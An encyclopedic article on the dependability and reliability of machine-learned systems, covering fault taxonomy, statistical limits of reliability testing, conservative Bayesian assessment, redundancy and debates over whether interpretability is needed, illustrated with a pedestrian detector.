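# Dependability and Reliability of Learned Systems, and Whether Interpretability Contributes to Them

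## What dependability, reliability and interpretability mean for a learned system

In computing, dependability is the ability of a system to deliver service that its users can justifiably trust. Engineers developed the idea for hardware and hand-written programs, but it now also has to cover systems that learn their behaviour from data, such as image classifiers, driving software and language models. A learned system can perform well even though nobody, including its makers, can explain how it produces a given output. Interpretability research tries to explain outputs by tracing them to causes that a person can understand. Many researchers hope this will make deployed systems more reliable, but whether it does is an open question. The question is hard to settle partly because reliability engineers and interpretability researchers often mean different things by "fault" and "cause".

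One example of a learned system is a pedestrian detector, a neural network that receives images from a car's camera and draws a box around each person in view. When a box appears in the car's path, an emergency braking system stops the car.

### Faults, errors and failures

Most of the vocabulary comes from Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues' *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), which continued work that a joint committee on terminology began in 1980. The paper gives two definitions of dependability. The older one is the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". It does not specify what counts as justification, which could be a long record of correct service or an understanding of how the system produces that service. Much of the dispute over interpretability is about which justification is acceptable. Under the newer definition, a system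 is dependable if its failures are no more frequent and no more severe than is acceptable, so someone has to decide what is acceptable before anyone can judge the system.

Dependability has five attributes in this scheme. Availability is readiness for correct service, and reliability is continuity of correct service. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and their surroundings. Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system, and maintainability is the ability to undergo modification and repair. These attributes can conflict, as in a car that never starts, which is safe for pedestrians but never available.

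Avižienis and colleagues describe a chain from fault to error to failure. A fault can cause an error, which is a wrong internal state, and an error can cause a failure, which is a departure from correct service. Suppose the engineers trained the detector on very few images of people in dark clothing at night. The flaw this leaves in the network is a fault, which lies dormant by day. On an unlit road, an image of a pedestrian in dark clothing activates the fault, and the network's internal state represents the pedestrian as part of the background, which is an error. The failure occurs when the detector's output omits the pedestrian. This failure is a new fault for the car as a whole, but the chain may stop there, because a radar unit that registers the pedestrian independently can still trigger the brakes.

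Engineers have four means of interrupting the chain:

- Fault prevention keeps faults out in the first place, for instance by collecting enough night images.
- Fault tolerance avoids failure although faults are present, as the radar does.
- Fault removal reduces the number and severity of faults, through checking, diagnosis and correction.
- Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain and what they are likely to cause.

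Fault prevention and fault tolerance enable a system to deliver trustworthy service, while fault removal and fault forecasting give people grounds for confidence that it can do so.

Two further points in the taxonomy are important for learned systems. First, a system can comply with its written specification and still fail, because Avižienis and colleagues define failure against the system's intended function, which the specification may describe badly. People sometimes recognise such a failure only from its consequences, and they may disagree about whether it was one. Second, assessors give weight to how a system was developed as well as how it behaves, because nobody knows a technology and its future use well enough to check every assumption behind a test, and there is no accepted probabilistic basis for assessing some attributes.

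### Reliability as a probability

The entry *reliability* (2015) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines the term as "ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval, under given conditions". The interval may be a time, a distance or a number of operating cycles. Electropedia treats dependability as an umbrella term and associates it with "justified confidence" in an item's operation.

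For equipment that runs continuously, the simplest model has a constant failure rate λ. The probability of surviving to time t without failure is then

R(t) = exp(−λt).

In the exponential model, which assumes a constant failure rate λ, the mean time to failure is 1/λ. If λ is 0.01 failures per hour, the mean is 100 hours, but the probability of lasting 100 hours is exp(−1), about 37 per cent. *Exponential*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends the model for the long middle part of a product's life, after early defects have appeared and before wear sets in.

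Software does not wear out, and a fixed deterministic program that fails on an image will fail on it every time. It is fair to ask where the probability comes from. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives two sources: assessors do not know which inputs trigger failures, and they do not know which inputs will arrive. For systems that act when called upon, the natural measure is the probability of failure on demand. It depends on the operational profile, which *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines as a probability distribution over a system's inputs in actual operation. Write P(x) for the probability that the next demand is x, and let F(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. Then

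probability of failure on demand = Σ P(x) · F(x), summed over all possible demands.

The same network can have very different probabilities of failure under different profiles, as an invented example shows. Suppose the detector misses one person in 10,000 by day, one in 1,000 at dusk and one in 50 at night. A commuter meets 90 per cent of pedestrians by day, 9 per cent at dusk and 1 per cent at night. The commuter's probability of failure on demand is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.09 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00038, or about one miss in 2,600 encounters. For a night-shift driver who meets 10 per cent by day, 10 per cent at dusk and 80 per cent at night, the probability is about 0.016, or one miss in 62 encounters.

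Each measure can be converted into the other if encounters are independent and arrive at a steady rate. At ten encounters an hour, λ is ten times the probability of failure on demand. The commuter then has a 96 per cent chance of driving ten hours without a miss, and the night driver has a 20 per cent chance. Independence is a strong assumption, since fog or a badly lit street produces misses in clusters. Zhao warns that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials, and even independent trials can give only a loose bound on a very small probability.

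*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) applies the measure to learned classifiers as the probability of misclassification per input, and *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) likewise treats every incorrect response as a failure. This is convenient but crude, because it counts a box wrongly drawn around a lamp-post the same as a missed child, although only the second is likely to kill someone. Safety therefore needs its own hazard analysis, and Zhao keeps it separate from reliability for this reason.

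The formula also implies that counting faults is a poor way to measure reliability. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure on average once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. Any technique that finds faults, including interpretability, therefore improves reliability only to the extent that it finds faults that ordinary use activates.

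### What a reliability claim needs

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a failure definition, an operational envelope and evidence. "The detector is 99.9 per cent reliable" has none of these. A failure definition would state whether a box drawn half a second late or a false alarm counts as a failure. The operational envelope is the range of users, inputs, tools and surroundings the claim covers. For the detector, this might be paved roads, in rain but not in heavy snow, with a clean camera of a given type. Evidence combines tests before release with monitoring and incident analysis afterwards. The evidence no longer holds when the system or its conditions change materially, so a new camera or a retrained network requires fresh tests of whatever the change affects.

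Pan and colleagues use self-driving test cars on Californian public roads as their worked example. They define failure as a disengagement, meaning an exit from autonomous mode, and measure disengagements against miles driven. The definition is usable because testers had to report disengagements. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it is imperfect, since a car can behave hazardously without anyone taking over.

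For systems that generate text or plan actions, Pan and colleagues widen the definition of failure to include the process as well as the result, so a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning counts as a reasoning failure. This choice is contestable, and it substantially changes how reliability is measured. Testers can detect bad outputs from inputs and outputs alone, but under the wider definition they must also inspect the process in some way. Pan and colleagues caution that the reasoning a model writes out may be a rationalisation after the fact, so reading it does not establish that the process was valid.

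### What learning changes

In conventional safety engineering, people derive requirements from hazards, refine them into a design, and write code that implements the design. The documentation lets an engineer trace a line of code back to the hazard it helps control. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) used ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, to examine how this process holds up when part of the software is learned. They found two obstacles.

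One difficulty with learned systems is the lack of a specification. Engineers use learning to detect pedestrians because no set of rules defines which arrangements of pixels are a pedestrian. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), from the DEEL project on dependable and explainable learning, quotes a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which excludes someone in a wheelchair, even though a car must stop for them too. The white paper says that data may sometimes be the only way to specify the intended function. Salay and Czarnecki argue, however, that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification. A specification covers a potentially infinite range of cases, whereas a training set is a finite sample that is not guaranteed to represent future inputs and in which dangerous situations are often rare.

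Engineers can write partial specifications. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) turns "identify pedestrians" into a checkable condition that no box drawn around a pedestrian may be more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole person. This condition captures only part of what the designers want, and AMLAS calls the difference between intention and explicit requirement the "semantic gap". Developers can also place requirements on the data. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, a table links the safety requirements for the learned component to requirements on its training and test images. For example, the training data leave out heavy snowfall because the brake's operating domain excludes it. Requirements can be traced to the data in this way, but not on to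 the system's behaviour, because training produces that behaviour by adjusting a great many numerical weights to reduce an error score, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

That opacity is the other obstacle. Salay and Czarnecki went through the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, weighted each by how strongly the standard recommends it, and asked which ones an engineer could still apply:

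| Situation | Verification methods still applicable | Testing methods still applicable |
|---|---|---|
| Readable implementation, no specification | 50% | 52% |
| Specification available, unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

An unreadable implementation rules out inspections and walkthroughs but leaves almost all testing possible. Comparing the methods lost with those that remain is a fair way to measure how badly learned components fit existing practice, but it does not measure reliability, because it weights each method according to the standard and not by the failures the method prevents. Both sides of the later debate can cite this comparison, one for the lost verification and the other for the remaining testing.

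The development process also changes. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides it into data management, model learning, model verification and deployment, with returns to the earlier stages whenever verification fails. A fault can enter at any stage. When the detector misses the walker in dark clothing, an engineer may blame the shortage of night images, the error score that treated all misses alike, the resulting weights, or a specification that never mentioned clothing. The taxonomy defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so identifying one always involves judgement. In a learned system, several candidates may be equally plausible, whereas engineers can usually trace an error in a written program to a faulty instruction.

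### Interpretability and its forms

The most quoted definition of interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, adopts a version of it but notes that a mathematical definition remains elusive. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) lists alternatives, including the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's decisions. These two definitions are not equivalent, since a driver who has used a car's object detector for a year may predict its misses at dusk very well without knowing what causes them.

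Some models, such as short decision trees, are simple enough to read. Salay and Czarnecki's example is a weather model whose parts stand for temperature and type of precipitation. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) sets a high standard for interpretability. A given person must understand the decision process from the predictor alone, including each parameter's role and how the parameters interact. Whether a model meets this standard depends on the person as well as the model, but a network that works on raw pixels does not meet it for anyone.

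A post hoc explanation uses a separate method to explain a trained model's outputs without changing the model. For the detector, this is typically a heat map over the image, brightest where changing the pixels would most affect the box. The map is easy to look at, but it may lack faithfulness, meaning agreement with the computation that produced the output.

Mechanistic interpretability directly studies the computation inside a learned network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that it is needed because "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Researchers train probes, small classifiers that detect a property such as "person present" from the network's internal activity. They use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite this activity as a few active features for people to label. They also switch off or replace parts of the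 network to see how the output changes.

### Three senses of "cause"

*Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) starts from the same popular definition and examines what the causes of a model's prediction are. There are at least three kinds of answer. Suppose the detector misses a woman who crosses the road far from any marked crossing. Inside the model, the cause is that the network's "person" signal depends heavily on painted stripes, and there were none. In training, the cause is that most photographs of pedestrians showed them at crossings. In the world, the cause is that stripes do not make anyone a pedestrian. The network had learned a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but may not hold elsewhere.

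Claims about causes inside a model differ in strength. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) ranks them on a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The paper's example is a language model's refusal of harmful requests, but the ladder also applies to the detector. If a probe can read "stripes present" from some layer, that association shows only that the information is there. If researchers alter that activity and boxes vanish, they have shown that the intervention has an effect under the conditions tested, but not that they have found the one mechanism responsible. The claim that this woman would have received a box had the activity been different is a counterfactual about a single case, and it needs still stronger evidence. Joshi and colleagues argue that published work often makes claims from a higher rung than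 its evidence supports. For instance, the label on a sparse autoencoder's feature may predict when the feature is active without establishing that the feature has any effect.

A pattern inside a network can help predict its behaviour without causing it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined models on a bracket-matching task. Models with a certain pattern of attention, the mechanism by which a network weighs parts of its input against each other, tended to apply a nesting rule to unfamiliar inputs. Yet blocking the pattern could make them follow the rule more strongly. An engineer could therefore have used the pattern to forecast behaviour, but reinforcing it to instil the rule might have had the opposite effect.

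Tracing a failure to its causes in training requires other tools. Barez and colleagues survey methods of training-data attribution. Some estimate how a model would differ if particular examples had carried more or less weight, and others search the training text for passages that match an output. Such methods could link the failure to detect the woman to the photographs at crossings, and so help developers decide which images to collect next.

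Neither kind of tracing shows whether the network was right to use a cue. A heat map can faithfully show that the network relies on stripes, but someone has to know that people also cross elsewhere to call that reliance a fault. This is close to Pearl's position, as *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* reports it, that explanation requires a causal model of the environment. Most people know enough about pedestrians to make that judgment, and Salay and Czarnecki remark that anyone could spot bad logic in a readable pedestrian detector. In a field where experts do not know what causes what, even a faithful explanation may leave its reader unable to tell whether the network is at fault or has found something new.

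### Five routes from tracing to reliability

Traceability could raise reliability before release by improving assessment, which is fault forecasting in the taxonomy. A detector may pass every test because all the test images show crossings. An assessor with evidence that it depends on the crossings' stripes would know that the measured failure rate will not hold in the countryside. Statistical theory is relevant here because it limits what testing alone can demonstrate, and philosophical arguments about what justifies trust are relevant too. Benchmarks show how far scores already diverge from dependable behaviour.

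Engineers can also use interpretability to look for flaws that testing has not triggered, by examining the network's internals or explanations of its outputs. Researchers can measure success directly in controlled experiments by planting a known flaw in a model and checking whether a tool, or a person using one, finds it. They can also check whether a method without access to the internals does as well. Adams's figures are a reason to ask how often a discovered flaw would have mattered in use.

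Repair requires more causal knowledge. An engineer who wants to remove the dependence on stripes must alter something that produces it, and the bracket-matching result illustrates the risk of altering something that only accompanies it. The right test compares the repaired model with the original on fresh inputs, including inputs unrelated to the flaw, and compares the repair with plain retraining on better data.

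Monitoring a system while it is in use is a form of fault tolerance. In a self-driving car, for example, a probe might flag internal activity that usually precedes a missed detection, and the car could slow down. The activity has to predict the error reliably, but it doesn't have to cause it. Laboratory tests can measure how many errors a monitor catches and how many false alarms it raises, but only field records that count both failures and the miles driven or requests handled can show that the service improved.

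The last route is through users. An explanation may help a driver, a doctor or a clerk notice a wrong output and overrule it, so that the combined system of person and machine tolerates the machine's fault. It may also persuade them to accept a wrong output. Experiments with people can separate the two effects if they compare decisions made with the explanation to those made with the output alone. Incident investigations add cases from real use, in which the person had little time or had stopped paying attention. For all five routes, standards record what authorities ask for and surveys of practitioners record what engineers do, but these are evidence about the failure rate only where someone has counted failures before and after.

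## Statistical theory: how much reliability testing can demonstrate

A long test without a failure is the most direct evidence of reliability that engineers can collect before release, and statistical theory limits what it can demonstrate. Suppose engineers show the pedestrian detector n pedestrians, and it finds them all. If its true probability of failure on demand is p and the demands are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. At 95 per cent confidence, the engineers can reject every value of p that gives a clean run less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value they cannot reject solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so the upper bound is

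p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. To demonstrate a failure probability of one in 10,000, the detector needs about 30,000 demands without a failure. If it fails once, the run has to be about 47,000 demands long to support the same claim. A common target for critical aircraft systems is one failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating that rate for a system that runs continuously takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years for a single machine.

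The 95 per cent means that a detector worse than the bound would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that the detector meets the bound.

Measuring behaviour is enough to support modest reliability claims. A run of 3,000 demands without a failure supports a claim of one failure in 1,000, and the test does not require looking inside the network.

### Very low failure rates

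Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot demonstrate the reliability people want from life-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

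Butler and Finelli examined two ways of shortening the test. One is to run it faster than real time, which helps if the system seldom receives an input. At a tenth of a second per test, testing would take 16 days for a system that handles one input a month, 32 years for one that handles an input every hour, and over a million years for a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second. These figures are optimistic, because systems with few inputs usually take longer to process each one and someone has to check the answers.

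The other way is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement with a reliability growth model. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

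Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treat the unknown failure rate λ as having a probability distribution that changes with the evidence. They started from a prior distribution that gives every rate equal weight. After t₀ hours without a failure, the distribution of λ has the density t₀·exp(−λt₀). Averaging the survival probability exp(−λt) over this distribution gives

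probability of surviving another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50 per cent chance of running for another 1,000 hours, a 10 per cent chance of running for another 9,000 and a 0.1 per cent chance of running for another million.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that equal weights are unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about a program before they test it. They therefore ask what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that the program had a 50 per cent chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer gave it a 46 per cent chance before the test, so the test added only four percentage points.

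Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, applied the classical calculation to driverless cars. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died in crashes in 2013, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, the cars must cover

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

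without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years, and Google's test fleet had covered 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. If the cars do kill people at about the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20 per cent means observing 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million clean miles would be enough to make the comparison for them.

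The blog Driverless Future objects that the calculation should count fatal crashes, not deaths, which raises the figure to 291 million miles. The correction is sensible, because deaths in the same crash are not independent, but it barely changes the result. Strigini defended Kalra and Paddock's conclusion in an exchange that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He also said that the conclusion depends on accident-free driving being the only evidence of safety.

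### What the calculation assumes

All these figures depend on assumptions that learned systems often violate.

The test inputs must come from the operational profile. Suppose that 1 per cent of the pedestrians a car meets use wheelchairs, but none of the 30,000 in the test did. The test then gives no bound on the failure rate for wheelchair users. The detector might miss every one of them, so the overall bound rises from one failure in 10,000 to about one in 100. The same problem arises whenever a system moves to a new city or a new group of users. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that nobody could test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another, because there was no measure of how demanding an environment is.

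The demands must also be independent. A camera that films a pedestrian for three seconds at ten frames a second produces 30 images, but a detector that fails on one will probably fail on most of the others. If the detector always passes or fails all 30 together, 30,000 such images amount to only 1,000 independent demands, and the bound is three in 1,000. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, accept that a car's successive decisions are at best approximately independent. One remedy is to model the dependence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds a second unknown, the chance that a run fails given that the previous run failed, and the assessor states how confident they are that failures cluster.

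A reliability estimate from testing applies only if the system stays the same during the test and afterwards. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, so only a long failure-free run after the repair can restore confidence. Changes are harder to check in a network than in hand-written software, where an engineer can inspect the lines that changed, because retraining can change every weight. A developer who releases a new version each month would need 30,000 fresh demands each month to keep claiming one failure in 10,000. Old test images don't count as fresh if the developer used them to choose the new version.

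Finally, a person or a program must judge correctly whether each output was a failure. If the judge misses half of all failures, a clean record of 30,000 demands supports a claim of no better than one failure in 5,000. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a retrospective on the pair's earlier paper, observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about the simulator and the judge then limit the claim. Judging is especially difficult for learned systems because they often lack a full specification. It is also harder when a safety mechanism intervenes. In Salako and Muhammad's example, a safety monitor makes a car brake and nothing bad happens. The braking may have prevented a collision or may have been unnecessary. To decide which, assessors must simulate what would have happened without it, so their failure count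 depends on the quality of the simulation.

### Weighting test results by use

Test inputs don't have to arrive in the same proportions as real ones if assessors estimate the real proportions separately. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, from a team led by University of Liverpool researchers, does this for classifiers. Its model uses the same frequency-weighted sum as the probability of failure on demand, but over small cells of the input space instead of single inputs.

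The assessor first chooses cells small enough that every input in a cell should have the same correct label, then estimates how often real inputs fall in each cell by smoothing the distribution of the data collected so far. Next, the assessor draws random inputs from each cell and counts how many the classifier gets wrong. Finally, the assessor multiplies each cell's frequency of use by its failure probability, adds up the products and carries the uncertainty in both estimates through to the total.

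An invented example with three very large cells shows the arithmetic:

| Cell | Frequency of use | Estimated failure probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in full view | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 0.000095 |
| Pedestrian partly hidden | 0.049 | 0.002 | 0.000098 |
| Pedestrian carrying a large object | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.000100 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.000293 |

The rarest cell accounts for only one pedestrian in 1,000, but it contributes as much to the total as the most common cell. The assessor also knows least about it. If its frequency has a standard error of 0.0005, its failure probability has a standard error of 0.03, and the other two rows are exact, then the total has a standard error of about 0.00006 and a 95 per cent upper bound of about 0.00039.

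This approach directs testing towards the cells that matter, and it needs no access to the network's internals. Its weakness is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The Liverpool team demonstrated the model on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells, but an image has a dimension for every pixel. For images, the team therefore compressed the data into a smaller set of features and sampled only some of the cells around images they already had. Most cells in a large input space contain no data. In the demonstration, the team labelled such cells by a vote among the classifier's own predictions, assuming that it does better than chance there. The model also relies on the collected data representing the operational profile, and the team acknowledges that they may not, because developers normally collect balanced data. Kinds of input that nobody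 has yet collected are as much of a problem for the Liverpool model as for the 3/n bound.

### Starting from prior evidence

If testing alone cannot support a strong claim, assessors can combine the test results with what they knew beforehand. But a prior distribution chosen for convenience may contain optimistic assumptions that nobody intended. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this. Assessors state only a few beliefs they can defend, and the analysis uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs is least favourable to the claim.

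Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. Their assessor has a prior confidence θ that the cars meet an engineering goal ε, set at a hundredth of the human death rate, and wants to claim a rate no worse than the human rate p. In the least favourable case, the true rate is either exactly ε or just above p. After n miles without a death,

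odds that the claim is true = θ/(1 − θ) × exp(n(p − ε)), approximately.

An assessor who is 90 per cent confident beforehand starts with odds of 9 to 1. Confidence of 95 per cent requires odds of 19 to 1, so the evidence from driving has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts with 10 per cent confidence needs 476 million miles, well above that figure.

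Under this method, no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim better than the goal ε, because the assessor gave no grounds for believing in anything better. Deaths also greatly increase the mileage required. In an example with 43 deaths, supporting a rate 20 per cent below the human one takes 5 billion miles under the classical calculation and 79 billion under the conservative one.

The method can also be used to calculate how much testing an update needs. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million clean miles, and its maker then releases a new version. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse can carry the whole record over. If the assessor is 99 per cent certain, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own, and at 80 per cent it needs about 170 million. The same calculation applies to an unchanged car that moves to another city.

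The level of detail in a failure log can change how much confidence an assessor can justify. Salako and Muhammad considered a safety monitor that fails once after a long run without failures. If the log records only that a failure occurred, further failure-free operation can restore the assessor's confidence. But if the log shows that the failure was a false alarm, and the assessor's prior evidence concerns only the overall failure rate, confidence falls to zero and no amount of failure-free operation can restore it. This is because the prior evidence doesn't rule out that a good monitor never raises false alarms, so under the least favourable prior, the false alarm shows that the monitor is bad.

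The argument then depends on where the prior confidence comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing it from simulation, verification, the record of similar systems and especially simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning. Such evidence may be wrong, and the chance that it is can dominate the risk. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini imagines that 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models have at most a one-in-ten-million chance of an accident per flight, and that the rest have a chance of one in 100. A passenger on a new model faces a risk of about 0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000, almost all of it from the less safe models. Strigini recommends backup arguments that limit how high the risk can be if the main argument fails. If the worst models had a chance of one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the passenger's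 risk would fall to about one in 100,000.

### Redundancy and run-time checks

Engineers can also build a reliable system from less reliable parts. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each output, and each fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculated that, at one input a second, such a system has about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour. Without assuming independence, they could say only that the chance was between zero and about 1 per cent.

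Butler and Finelli report an experiment by Knight and Leveson that gives good evidence against independence. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that versions can fail together even when their developers never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If they failed independently, both would miss the same pedestrian once in a million. But if all the misses occur among the 1 per cent of pedestrians who are hardest to detect, each detector misses one in ten of those. Even if the detectors fail independently within that group, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000. Networks trained on similar photographs are likely to have difficulty with the same pedestrians.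 A radar unit should share fewer of the camera's difficulties, but its designers still have to show how many it shares.

Testing cannot easily show whether software versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. They fail together about a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent, yet a century of testing would probably not reveal the dependence.

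Another option is to require less reliability from the learned part. In the arrangement that Salako and Muhammad describe, a learned driving system proposes an action, a checker approves or rejects it, and a fallback system can bring the car to a safe state. If the learned part makes a dangerous proposal once in 10,000 decisions and the checker misses one dangerous proposal in 1,000, a dangerous action gets through once in ten million decisions. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence by testing the whole system would take 30 million decisions. Testing each part to 95 per cent confidence would take only 30,000 decisions for the learned part and 3,000 dangerous proposals for the checker, but would guarantee only 90 per cent confidence that both bounds hold.

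This approach reduces testing only if engineers can deliberately produce realistic dangerous proposals. If they wait for the learned part to make 3,000 of them, they still need 30 million decisions. Retraining can also change which dangerous proposals the learned part makes, and therefore how many the checker misses. The approach works best when a simple rule, such as a limit on speed or temperature, is enough to identify danger. A checker that has to recognise a pedestrian must solve the same perceptual problem as the detector, so it will probably be a learned component too.

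### What other evidence would have to supply

Suppose an assessor wants 95 per cent confidence that a detector fails at most once in a million demands, and can run 30,000 tests. By the odds formula, passing them all raises the odds by only 3 per cent, so to reach 95 per cent the assessor must have been nearly 94.9 per cent confident before testing. For a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 demands, passing the same tests multiplies the odds by up to 20, so an assessor who starts at about even odds can reach 95 per cent.

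Most of the confidence in a claim that the failure rate is far below 3/n therefore has to come from other evidence. That evidence also has to support the judgements on which testing relies, such as whether a new version is no worse than the old one, whether the test omitted an important kind of input, and whether two components fail on the same inputs. Interpretability could in principle help with each judgement, as in the case of the detector that relied on painted stripes.

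But the need for more evidence does not mean that interpretability can supply it. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that even for established methods, nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property of software turns out to be false. Their 1993 paper gives the probability that a method will succeed next time as (n + 1)/(n + 2), if it has succeeded n times out of n and the assessor had no earlier opinion of it. An inspection method would need 18 successes and no failures to justify 95 per cent confidence in the next system it approves. If a success means a system that fails at most once in a million demands, confirming each success with 95 per cent confidence takes 3 million demands without a failure.

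Researchers can test an inspection method with much less effort on systems whose failures are frequent enough to observe. Applying the results to systems that almost never fail is an extrapolation, and Butler and Finelli warn that a method that is accurate at moderate failure rates may not be accurate at very low ones.

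## Arguments over whether reliability requires understanding

Testing alone can support only modest reliability claims, so stronger claims also need other evidence. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that this evidence has to come from understanding the model. Others argue that sound engineering, expert scrutiny and a good track record are enough, as they are for many medicines. The two camps disagree mainly about which assumptions an assessor may rely on without examination.

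### Error estimates and their assumptions

In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Luigi Scorzato makes a detailed philosophical case for understanding, starting from a distinction between statistical and systematic uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from sources of error whose distribution scientists know, such as well-studied noise in an instrument. Systematic uncertainty comes from all other sources, including biased samples and inaccurate models. Scientists can calculate statistical uncertainty, but they need further assumptions to estimate systematic uncertainty.

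More data cannot remove the need for assumptions, because infinitely many models fit any set of observations. For example, a detector that passes 30,000 tests, none of which includes a wheelchair user, might detect every wheelchair user or miss them all, and the test results do not show which is more likely.

Scorzato finds that each of the usual ways of estimating a network's errors depends on an assumption. A network's confidence scores tend to overstate its accuracy more as inputs become less like the training data. Bayesian estimates depend on a prior distribution, and the standard theorems that let data outweigh the prior do not apply when a model has as many parameters as data points. Developers can train a second network to flag doubtful outputs, but then they rely on two networks instead of one. The success rate on test data is informative only if future data resemble the test data.

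Traditional science also depends on assumptions that nobody can fully test. Newton's laws passed every test for two centuries before physicists found cases in which they fail. Scorzato argues that deep networks differ in how many assumptions they depend on and whether anyone can review them. A scientific theory typically applies a few equations and parameters to a wide range of phenomena, and evidence from other fields constrains the parameters. With a deep network, nobody knows which details of training affect the outcome, so the full list of assumptions has to include the initial weights and the training data.

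Estimating the range of error in a model's predictions requires deciding which alternative models are reasonable. Scientists largely agree on the alternatives to a simple theory, but a deep network has countless equally reasonable variants, so the range of error is wide and its width is uncertain. Scorzato equates interpretability with the simplicity of a model's assumptions, and calls it "a precondition for a plausible assessment of the reliability".

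Mechanistic interpretability has a different aim. Nobody can follow the millions of operations in a large physics simulation, but a few equations determine them all, and Scorzato thinks understanding the equations is enough. Tracing a mechanism inside a network would help only if it led to a short list of conditions under which the output is stable. Ordinary testing can also shorten the list. If developers retrain a detector from many random starting points and it always misses the same pedestrians, they have some evidence that the starting point does not matter.

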